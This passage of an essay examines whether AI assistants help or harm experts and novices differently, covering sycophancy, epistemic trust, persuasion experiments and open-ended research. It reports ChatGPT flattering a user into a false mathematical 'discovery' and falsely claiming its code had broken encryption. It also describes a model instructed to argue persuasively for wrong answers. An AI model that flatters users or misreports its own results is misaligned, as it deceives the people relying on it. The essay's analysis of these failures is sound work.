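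Knowing that praise is empty may not cancel its effect either. In a 1997 experiment that Requarth describes, B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised them. Participants who knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played still rated their own performance more highly than people who received neutral feedback. So an expert who knows that chatbots flatter may discount what a chatbot says about the subject but still become overconfident in their own work.

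### Varying sycophancy and expertise together

None of these experiments varied both how agreeable the assistant was and how expert its users were. The studies of sycophancy tested students or the general public, and the studies in earlier sections that compared experts with novices used advice that did not depend on what the user believed. An's claim that agreement helps experts and harms novices therefore appears not to have been tested directly. An acknowledges that few experiments compare the conditions under which AI narrows performance gaps with those under which it widens them.

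A direct test would give experts and novices the same cases, record their first answers, and then randomly assign each person to an independent or an agreeable assistant. Some cases would have to be hard enough for experts to get wrong, because when an expert is right, the assistant's agreement doesn't show whether it is independent. The simple model in the previous section predicts that both groups would do worse with the agreeable assistant, especially novices. If An is right that experts benefit from deference, experts should do better with it, at least when the task is to improve a draft over several rounds.

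An experiment under way at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology comes close to this design. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, the researchers vary two kinds of sycophancy and measure how good people's decisions are. In numerical sycophancy, the assistant shifts its answer towards what the user believes, while verbal sycophancy affects only the tone. The researchers suspect that the best level differs between users, and that an encouraging tone might suit an unsure new employee while an experienced manager might prefer plain facts.

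The researchers ask participants at the start how confident they are. This doesn't measure what they know, because a confident novice and a confident expert would give similar answers.

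## How can novices judge answers they cannot check?

Novices who can't find the error in an answer can still ask whether its source deserves their trust. Philosophers worked on this problem long before chatbots, because everyone is a novice in most subjects. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that people can rationally believe things without having their own evidence for them. For example, someone who has never read a study of lung cancer can have good reason to believe that researchers have good evidence that smoking causes it.

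Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. No one person could have done the experiment, and a physicist who insisted on checking every earlier result would never get to do new research.

Hardwig concludes that laypeople should usually defer to experts instead of making up their own minds. A layperson may raise a good objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is good. Questioning an expert exposes only the more obvious frauds, and asking a second expert about the first just adds another person to rely on. Hardwig's one important exception is that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who seems biased or dishonest. Bias matters less among experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments. By the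 same reasoning, an assistant's tendency to agree should do more harm to novices than to experts.

Hardwig's chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. A chatbot's answer may rest on published research, a calculation it has just run, or nothing, and the wording can look the same in each case.

### Judging the argument or the arguer

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) was more hopeful than Hardwig that novices could have good grounds for choosing whom to trust. He asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and considered five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Chatbot users face a similar choice when two assistants disagree, or when an assistant contradicts a doctor.

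Novices often can't judge whether an argument's premises are true and support its conclusion, because the premises are usually part of what only experts know. They can instead judge the arguer by how the debate goes. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a bridge is safe. A town councillor can't check their calculations, but may notice that one engineer answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks answering more of the objections can be a reasonable sign of greater expertise. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can give those too.

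Signs of expertise, such as ready answers to objections, lose most of their value with a chatbot. A person usually needs real knowledge to answer ten objections in a row, but a language model can produce a plausible reply to almost any objection, including a correct one. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations made users more confident in language models' answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

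Novices can still judge an answer by following its argument when they understand part of it. If a chatbot's tax advice includes a sum that doesn't add up or misquotes a letter the user can check, the user has reason to doubt the rest. Having two assistants argue against each other might also restore some of the value of a debate.

### When agreement counts

Asking several experts seems an obvious way to settle a disagreement, but Goldman shows that extra opinions can be worthless. Suppose an expert, X, believes a claim, H. By Bayes' rule, a novice who learns this should multiply the odds that H is true by

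P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

If a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the novice should multiply the odds again, by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A guru's blind follower agrees with the guru whether or not the guru is right, so the second ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who agrees with X 80% of the time both when X is right and when X is wrong. Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. This might be the case if Y did a separate experiment, or looked for flaws in X's reasons before accepting them.

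Suppose a chatbot answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy, and a novice with no prior opinion asks a second chatbot to confirm one of its answers. The second chatbot agrees.

| Second assistant | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the first | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Shares many of its errors | 95% | 60% | 93.4% |
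| Makes unrelated errors | 90% | 10% | 98.8% |

Asking the same model again is close to consulting a copy of it. Models from different companies may behave more like the middle row, because they learn from much of the same text. A novice can learn more from their disagreements. In the middle row, the two assistants disagree on only 8.5% of questions, but those include 40% of the first assistant's errors. The novice won't know which assistant is right, but will know which answers to have an expert check.

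Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that opinions which depend on one another can still add evidence. He holds that Goldman's formal argument against this relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement could be informative if, for instance, the follower chose the leader carefully, because that choice would be evidence that the leader is reliable. Similarly, if many doctors compared several AI assistants and settled on one, their choice would give a novice some evidence of its quality, even if the doctors now copied its answers.

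### Credentials, motives and track records

Goldman treats degrees and professional licences as a kind of agreement, because the people who award them have judged that the holder knows the field's methods and basic facts. The nearest equivalents for a chatbot are its results on examinations and benchmark tests. These help a novice choose an assistant, but they are a weaker guide than a person's credentials. A doctor who passes a hard examination can usually handle simpler tasks in the same field, while an assistant that passes may still fail at some of them. A novice also can't tell from an average score whether a particular answer is wrong. A human expert who reads the answer can tell, but the novice is then relying on the expert.

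Novices can often find signs of bias more easily than signs of skill. Goldman cites research on reports about new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. A reader can take a report's sponsor into account without any medical knowledge.

Novices can treat a chatbot's tendency to please in the same way. They can give little weight to its agreement with an opinion they have stated and more to its disagreement, which this bias makes less likely. This method is harder to use for choosing between assistants, because most of them may share the bias. Goldman sees a similar difficulty when a whole discipline shares a bias, since novices then can't rely on its members to correct each other.

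Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can't normally tell whether an expert's past answers were right, but some answers become easy to check later. Only someone with special knowledge can say today whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it does. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose an engine can see whether it runs after the repair.

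Novices can use a chatbot's track record to judge it when they can see the outcomes of its answers, such as whether a program runs or a recipe turns out well. But a good record with recipes is weak evidence about the quality of legal advice, and the company may have since replaced the model that gave the earlier answers. Outcomes can also mislead, because a program may run and still give wrong results, and a patient may recover despite bad advice.

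A broader objection to Goldman is that novices need expertise to use these signs well. They have to know whether an examination tests the relevant skill, or whether a reply really answers an objection. This seems right about close contests between serious experts, but it is weaker for simple signs such as a sponsor's name or a failed repair, which can at least keep novices away from some bad sources.

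### Assistants that are always wrong

People often fail to act on an adviser's bad track record unless someone confirms the errors, as Jones, Wong and colleagues found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In four experiments, participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

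In the first three experiments, the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant. Some participants received feedback, learning the correct answer after each conversation.

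In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the fifth question was one they felt unsure about. In the third, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the AI had to persuade them to give up a right answer.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adopted the AI's fifth answer after four right ones | Adopted the AI's fifth answer after four wrong ones |
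|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unsure of own answer | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2, unsure of own answer | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3, confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3, confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The figures for the third experiment cover only the students who had a conversation. Others saw a hint that named an answer without giving reasons.

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the AI significantly less persuasive afterwards, even though the students had some success in judging its arguments. When the AI disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the second experiment, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Afterwards, they also rated the always-wrong AI as incorrect more often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to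 conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

Feedback made people warier of a bad adviser but also more willing to follow a good one when it was wrong. In the third experiment, 67% of students who knew the AI had been right four times gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had the same AI but no feedback. Following the AI was reasonable, because it had just corrected two of their confident mistakes.

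Of the students who had learned that the AI was wrong four times, 61% in the first experiment and 21% in the third still adopted its next answer. This resembles what *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) calls strong automation bias, in which people follow a system despite knowing of the evidence against it. Only the 61% were significantly more than the researchers would expect to switch by chance.

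A chatbot's arguments can help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but they can also make people more likely to accept both. In the third experiment, the AI led students to abandon a right answer they were confident in 42% of the time when it conversed with them, compared with 17% when it gave only a hint. On earlier questions without feedback, conversation persuaded students of right answers 81% of the time and of wrong ones 48% of the time, while hints persuaded them of right answers no more often than wrong ones.

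In the fourth experiment, which recruited adults online, the advisers were either other participants or GPT-5. Human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% of the time when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood. This fits the idea that a persuasive argument is a weaker sign of truth when it comes from an AI, but the contrast between human and AI advisers was not statistically significant.

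### Did expertise help?

Students in the first three experiments also rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves higher were more confident and more accurate on the initial questions, but no better at resisting the AI, and in probability they were slightly easier to persuade. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, and Jones and colleagues suggest that this habit may protect people more than expertise does.

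This is weak evidence about real experts. Students rated their own knowledge, and only 3% of the ratings were at the advanced level. The researchers also chose each student's questions based on that student's confidence, so students who knew more had little chance to benefit from being sure of more answers. The experiments offered no money for accuracy, and they used an assistant that deliberately defended false answers, which differs from one that makes occasional mistakes.

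People who were right were harder to sway when they were more confident. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI could talk someone out of a right answer 82% of the time if they were 50% confident, and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. But participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. The questions were unusually misleading, so people may do better on others. Still, confidence can lead people who are wrong to reject good advice, just as it leads experts to reject bad advice.

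### Why novices may not know what they lack

People can use their confidence to decide when to defer only if it is well calibrated, meaning it matches how often they are right. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that poor performers tend to overestimate their performance, while strong performers tend to underestimate theirs. The usual explanation is that recognising a right answer often takes the same knowledge as producing one. The biology student in the first section, for example, didn't know that a small trial can miss a real effect, which both caused the mistake and kept the student from noticing it.

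Some researchers object that the pattern may be a statistical artefact. Suppose everyone who takes a 20-question test guesses they got 13 right. People who scored 8 overestimated by 5, and people who scored 18 underestimated by 5. The results will look like Kruger and Dunning's, although the low scorers were no worse at judging themselves than the high scorers. Luck adds to the effect, because people who were unlucky on the test will also seem to have overrated themselves.

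In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) used a statistical model designed to reduce this problem. They gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test, had them consult ChatGPT on every one, and compared their results with those of 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study.

The model separates people's general tendency to overestimate themselves from how loosely their estimates follow their skill. Without AI, people overestimated themselves and their estimates followed skill loosely, which together produce the Dunning-Kruger pattern. With ChatGPT, people still overestimated themselves, but the looseness disappeared. Even so, the lowest-scoring group judged itself poorly, scoring 10.8 on average but estimating 15.3. Scores with ChatGPT also depend heavily on ChatGPT, so they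 are a poor measure of a person's own skill. About 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the questions and accepting its answers.

A second study compared 245 people who used ChatGPT with 207 who worked alone. Its results were not reassuring about people's judgement either, even though participants expected extra pay for accurate estimates.

| | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
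|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount, so they overestimated about as much with it as without it. The title of Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, goes further than these averages support.

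In the first study, participants who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did, and did not score higher. Participants' confidence averaged 82% for their right answers and 77% for their wrong ones, so someone who rechecked only the answers they felt unsure about would have missed many of the errors.

AI could still plausibly make self-assessment worse. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people, especially novices, to check. A student who reads a chatbot's solution may not learn that the problem is hard, as they would after struggling with it for an hour.

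A larger experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) did not find this harm. Its 704 participants predicted how many questions they would get right on a six-question final test. Those who had used an AI assistant underestimated their scores by 0.53 questions on average, and those who had worked without one by 0.93. The experiment's five groups showed no statistically significant differences in these errors or in how well people's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. The experiment did not separate experts from novices, so AI could still hide novices' mistakes from them while leaving experts' self-assessment unchanged.

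## What happens in open-ended research?

In most of the experiments described so far, the experimenters had chosen the question and knew the answer. In open-ended research, the person using the assistant has to choose the question, and a bad choice can waste months even if the assistant answers correctly. For example, a chemist may get sound instructions for purifying a compound that is useless.

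Mistakes also compound, because a conclusion usually depends on many earlier steps. In an invented example, an assistant makes a mistake in 5% of steps. An expert finds and corrects 90% of these mistakes and a novice 20%, so each step ends up right 99.5% of the time for the expert and 96% for the novice. After 20 steps, the chance that every step is right is about 90% (0.995²⁰) for the expert and about 44% (0.96²⁰) for the novice. The gap is 3.5 points on a single step and 46 points on the whole project, so an experiment that tests people on separate questions could miss most of it. The calculation exaggerates the problem when an early mistake soon leads to an obvious contradiction. But feedback in research is often slow, so a biologist may base several other ideas on a wrong one before an experiment exposes it.

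Even a correct result may be worthless. Someone new to a field can't easily tell whether a result is important, decades old or a trivial consequence of a known theorem. Judging this requires knowing what other researchers have tried and what they still want to know.

### Two cases from 2025

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter in Ontario who had not finished high school, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes how the conversation grew over three weeks and 300 hours into a supposed mathematical discovery. The Times worked from Brooks's record of the chat, which ran to more than 3,000 pages.

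Brooks remarked early on that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT praised the remark as insightful. Together they developed "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT wrote programs to test the theory on encryption. When the programs made little progress, it falsely reported that they had worked. At its urging, Brooks warned the US National Security Agency and others that he could break the codes protecting global payments. Hardly anyone replied, and ChatGPT told him this showed how serious the findings were.

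Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him each time. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the work for the newspaper, objected that it mixed the technical and informal meanings of the same words. A mathematician would see that as a warning sign, but Brooks saw only long, orderly replies that looked rigorous.

Brooks also asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, about his theory. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), he first asked a leading question, and Gemini replied that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory worked. About a week later, he opened a new chat and asked neutrally how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. This time Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. Brooks passed messages between Gemini and ChatGPT for half an hour, until ChatGPT admitted that the discovery was false.

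Switching to a different chatbot was therefore not enough to give Brooks an independent opinion. The New York Times journalists confirmed this by giving parts of the original conversation to Gemini and Claude, which both continued it much as ChatGPT had. Starting a new conversation and asking a question that didn't suggest its own answer did help him.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies the limits of quantum computers, had a very different experience that September, when GPT-5 supplied a step in a proof he was writing with Freek Witteveen (Aaronson, 2025, *The QMA Singularity*). They were studying a matrix, E(θ), whose entries change as a number θ goes from 0 to 1. They needed to show that its largest eigenvalue (one of a set of numbers that characterise a matrix) could not start near 0 and then stay extremely close to 1 for long.

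GPT-5's first answer took five minutes and was confident, plausible and wrong. Aaronson explained how he knew it was wrong, and the model tried again. After a few rounds, and within half an hour, it suggested studying this function:

Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = Σ 1/(1 − λᵢ(θ))

Here the λᵢ(θ) are the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of 0.999 adds 1,000 to the sum and one of 0.999999 adds a million, so the sum becomes very large when the largest eigenvalue gets close to 1. The function is also a ratio of two polynomials whose complexity the researchers could limit, which restricts how it can change with θ. Aaronson and Witteveen checked for themselves that the function did what they needed.

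Aaronson's expertise let him recognise the wrong answers, explain their errors and confirm the right answer, but it did not give him that answer. He writes that the function should have been obvious to him, and other researchers pointed out in the comments that versions of it are standard tools in neighbouring areas. One commenter proposed a different function that Aaronson thought would simplify the proof further.

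Both men doubted what they were told, but only Aaronson pointed to specific flaws. Brooks asked if his theory was real, which gave ChatGPT no new information. Batista and Griffiths showed that an assistant that builds on its user's hypothesis can agree with it repeatedly without adding evidence. Aaronson also had a fixed target that an answer could clearly miss. The conversation with Brooks moved from encryption to levitation machines and messages from aliens, so his theory always had another use to try and no setback could refute it.

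### Why two cases cannot measure a gap

The comparison illustrates how expertise could protect people, but we can't use it to estimate how often it does. The New York Times reported on Brooks because his conversation went badly, and Aaronson wrote about his own because it went well, so both stories could have appeared whether assistants mislead one expert in five or one in a thousand.

Other experts reported less success with chatbots in the comments on Aaronson's post. Sam Hopkins, who had tried them in similar research, wrote that most of his exchanges ended with arguments containing hidden mistakes that took a long time to find. Geoffrey Irving described a calculation in which GPT-5 made the same conceptual mistake he had just made. He had already noticed his error and pointed it out, but someone who hadn't noticed it would have taken the matching answer as confirmation. We don't hear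 from experts who never found the mistake, or from novices who used a chatbot sensibly and had nothing dramatic to report.

The cases also differ in many ways besides expertise. Brooks used an earlier and probably more sycophantic ChatGPT model than Aaronson did. His conversation lasted hundreds of times as long, and a new memory feature let ChatGPT draw on his previous chats. Specialists disagreed about whether his mental health contributed. To measure a gap, researchers would have to follow representative groups of experts and novices working on comparable problems and count every outcome.

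### When papers become easier to write than to judge

Submissions to arXiv, a free archive that screens scientific papers and posts them, usually before peer review, rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The following month, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and that AI has put this limit in doubt. The cap is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

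arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it, so the cap is a response to the burden of judging papers and not a ban on a method. Gault (2026), reporting for 404 Media, quotes arXiv's complaints about thin papers, papers that divide one study into several, and dense AI-written papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors was taking up much of the volunteer moderators' time.

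A cap on submissions doesn't distinguish good papers from bad ones. Avasthi (2026), a scientist who objects to the cap, argues that arXiv is matching the pace of science to the time its volunteers have, and notes that even rejected papers count towards the limit. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so large teams can easily avoid it. The surge in submissions is weak evidence about novices, because it could come from newcomers submitting work they can't judge or from established scientists submitting work they haven't taken the time to judge.

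STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to test whether authors understand their own papers. The committee for its 2027 meeting says that AI makes it much easier to make progress on important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. Such authors could submit a correct proof yet be unable to answer basic questions about it.

STOC therefore requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but a human author must give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each author may appear on no more than five. STOC also requires all listed authors to be human and to disclose any substantive use of AI.

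The video requirement treats understanding as separate from correctness, which makes sense for a conference where people come to learn from one another. But the conference may lose a true and important result because its author can't explain it. The video is also an imperfect test of understanding, because reviewers can't ask questions and an author can rehearse an explanation written by an AI, like the well-coached witnesses Goldman warns about.

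Submissions roughly doubled despite the rules. STOC had about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new policies. The public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, contains 1,665, though nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules.

### Checking as the bottleneck

Scientists' reports also suggest that the hard part of research is shifting from having ideas to testing them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom with records of how people use Google's Gemini. Scientists who saved time with AI saved just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

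Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. For someone who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three quarters. About 44% of all respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

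The survey participants came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and they reported their own time use. The survey also doesn't compare experts with novices. If the trend is real, though, it makes the skills that novices lack more valuable, because a scientist with 300 ideas instead of three can't test them all and has to judge which are worth a month's work.

Usage records suggest that scientists already adjust their checking to the task. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more scientific expertise. Scientists who didn't follow up may have checked the answer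 elsewhere or found nothing wrong with it, so the other two thirds of requests don't measure over-reliance.

The same study found that scientists often ask AI to propose what to investigate when they are exploring new directions, but usually supply the idea themselves when they are developing a particular question. The assistant therefore most influences how the research is framed when scientists have the fewest firm opinions to compare that framing with.

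### Authors outside their field

AI might do the most harm when it helps people write papers in fields they don't know, and scientists who write with AI seem to move between fields more. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) used the wording of papers to estimate how much of each author's writing resembled AI text. It compared 244,062 authors who scored high on this measure with 211,911 who scored low, matched on other characteristics. The two groups had been similarly productive before, but the high scorers published more after 2022. They also explored a wider range of fields.

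This is a correlation, and curious people may be more likely both to try AI and to change fields. It also doesn't show whether their papers outside their own field contain more mistakes. A physicist who writes a paper on ecology with an AI assistant's help may bring a useful method, miss a basic fact about ecosystems, or both.

Studies of paper quality give slightly more direct evidence, though they don't separate readers inside a field from those outside it. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more complex writing went with higher quality in papers written without AI but lower quality in papers written with it, as judged by later publication and reviewers' scores. Readers who treat polished, sophisticated prose as a sign of sound work, as people outside a field often must, can now be misled.

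Reviewers who use AI seem to be more generous to papers written with it. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), papers with signs of AI assistance received lower scores on average. But reviews with signs of AI assistance gave those papers scores 0.63 points higher than human reviews did, compared with 0.25 points higher for other papers. Perhaps these reviewers overlooked weaknesses that an unaided reader would have seen. They may instead have been less careful to begin with, or received different papers.

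### When a computer can check the proof

In mathematics, a program called Lean solves part of this problem by checking proofs. A person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and Lean's small core tests whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof, no matter how eminent or persuasive its author is. In late 2026, AI systems proved several long-open results, and Lean verified the proofs.

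A novice who runs Lean can be about as sure as an expert that such a proof is valid, without understanding any of it, so the gap between them nearly disappears for this one kind of error. But the novice has to run the check or get the result from someone trustworthy. ChatGPT told Brooks that its programs had broken encryption when they hadn't, and a chatbot could also report a successful check that never took place.

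A formal checker might also have helped Brooks before he had any proof. To use one, he would have had to state the claims of chronoarithmics exactly. Tao's objection suggests that no exact statement existed, and failing to produce one would have been a useful warning.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For instance, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If someone uses these numbers to prove that a company's income minus its costs is never negative, Lean will accept the proof even if the company is losing money. A statement can also be true because it applies to nothing. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, since there are no such numbers.

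These examples are easy to spot, but a statement in advanced mathematics may depend on dozens of definitions, any of which could differ slightly from the usual one, so reading it correctly still takes an expert. This is much less work than checking the proof, because a one-page statement can have a proof of several hundred pages. Other experts can also share the work by agreeing on definitions in advance.

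Experts are also still needed to judge whether a result matters. In May 2026, Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* discussed GPT-5.5 Pro's solution of a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows hardly faster than *n*, as *n* to a power that gets ever closer to 1. The model refuted this by constructing sets of points with about *n*^(1+*ε*) such pairs, where *ε* is fixed at around 10⁻³⁸.

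That difference is far too small to see. With a trillion points, the extra factor of *n*^*ε* would increase the count by less than one part in 10³⁶. But the size of *ε* doesn't matter to mathematicians here, because any fixed number above zero shows that the conjecture is false. Aaronson calls the problem one of the central open ones in its field, and the construction disproved the conjecture with powerful tools from a different branch of mathematics. A novice could still reasonably conclude that Erdős had been right for all practical purposes and that the result was a technicality. A proof checker can't assess why the result matters.

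### What experts are worth when the assistant is better

Aaronson wrote in September 2025 that AI could help people who otherwise knew what they were doing, but that it almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper in his field. Eight months later he wrote about an AI that had solved a famous problem. Most arguments that experts can correct an AI assistant assume that the experts know better than it does, which is true of fewer and fewer tasks.

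Suppose an expert who is right 80% of the time answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and overrules the assistant whenever they disagree. If the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, the results depend on the assistant's accuracy as follows.

| Assistant's accuracy | Errors the expert removes | Errors the expert adds | Share of disagreements in which the expert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
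| 70% | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 90% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 99% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

An expert who overrode the best assistant in the table whenever they disagreed would add about 25 errors for every one removed. The expert would get only 800 answers right, while a novice who accepted all of the assistant's answers would get 990. If the expert and the assistant tend to fail on the same questions, as people and AI often do, the expert is right in an even smaller share of disagreements.

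The expert should still correct the assistant, but only with much stronger evidence. When the assistant is right 99% of the time, the odds that a given answer is wrong are 1 to 99. To conclude that an answer is probably wrong, the expert needs evidence that is more than 99 times as likely to turn up if the answer is wrong as if it is right. A counterexample is strong enough, as is a calculation showing that the answer is impossible, but a vague sense that something is off is not. As assistants become more accurate, an expert's unsupported opinion therefore loses its value sooner than the ability to find a decisive test.

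The threshold is lower when accepting a wrong answer would do more harm. If it would do 50 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might in the design of a bridge, then evidence only about twice as likely to appear when the answer is wrong as when it is right is enough to justify rejecting it. Often the expert can also ask for another check before deciding, which makes good use of a suspicion that is usually mistaken but occasionally important.

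Better assistants may shrink the gap in error detection because the errors they still make are hard for experts to catch too. Suppose experts catch 80% of an assistant's obvious errors and 10% of its subtle ones, while novices catch 20% and 5%. An early assistant makes eight obvious errors and two subtle ones in every 100 answers, so experts catch 66% of its errors and novices 17%. A later assistant makes only one error in every 100 answers, a subtle one. Experts then catch 10% of its errors and novices 5%, so the gap falls from 49 points to 5. Both groups still end up with far fewer wrong answers than before.

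These figures are invented, and nobody knows how quickly real assistants' errors become too subtle for experts to catch, though the rate probably varies between fields. In the meantime, experts may contribute more by choosing problems than by correcting answers. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026), a study of 900 AI agents working in 35 laboratories found that their research was rigorous but less novel than people's and still needed human guidance. Experts may not keep this advantage either, given how fast AI took over the kind of work Aaronson described.

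### Fields without a decisive check

A mathematician can use a proof checker to settle within minutes whether a proof is valid. A biologist can also get a decisive answer about what a protein does, but, as Codreanu told Hall, only by making the protein and testing it in a living system. Novices can learn from a failed experiment as well as experts can, if someone competent designed it. Philosophy and public policy may have no equivalent test.

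Suppose someone asks an assistant whether it is wrong to break a promise to a person who has died. The assistant can construct an argument, and a proof checker such as Lean could in principle confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. However, people who disagree about the argument almost always disagree about its premises. A philosopher will know which premises other philosophers reject and why, while a novice may mistake a contested premise for an obvious truth. But two philosophers can know the same objections and still disagree, so a novice who disagrees with one of them has not necessarily made an error.

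Policy questions are partly factual. If a city bans cars from its centre, anyone can eventually count the cars and the empty shops, but by then other things will have changed too, and no one can observe the same city without the ban. People may also agree on every fact and still disagree about how much quiet streets are worth. An assistant that agrees with its user can therefore support opposite policies for different people without anyone ever detecting this from the results.

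Evidence from the social sciences suggests that AI is weaker in fields where research is open-ended. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes how 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had developed from the scientists' own papers. The models did worst in fields with several competing theories, where ideas must be interpreted in context. Senior social scientists were the most critical. No model proposed on its own that an effect might not exist, something human scientists do more readily.

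The raters judged these ideas without testing them. They favoured ideas that resembled their own, and preferred ideas that were likely to be true over ideas that were new. An expert may therefore reject an assistant's suggestion because it is wrong or because it is unfamiliar, and it is hard to tell which in a field without decisive checks.

Using another AI as the judge doesn't solve the problem, because automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. However, a model that the researchers trained on the scientists' ratings agreed with the scientists about as much as human peer reviewers agree with one another. A novice can use such a model to find out what experts in a field would probably think of an idea, but the model will also have learned any prejudice those experts share.

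Expertise may also offer less protection in open-ended research. According to Larrick and Feiler, real expertise requires a predictable task and feedback that is prompt and accurate. These conditions rarely hold in policy and hardly ever in philosophy. An experienced adviser may have advised on 20 reforms without learning which ones worked. Such an adviser can still catch an assistant's false statistic or misreading of a law, but so can a novice who takes the time to look it up. The adviser may be better at the central judgement of whether the policy is wise, but nobody can measure that advantage by counting errors.

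## Which designs and rules narrow the gap?

Most remedies for over-reliance aim to make people more careful, but a novice who merely trusts an assistant less also loses its good advice, as the invented figures on measurement showed. A useful remedy makes people better at telling good advice from bad, and to narrow the gap it must help novices more than experts.

### Training and warnings

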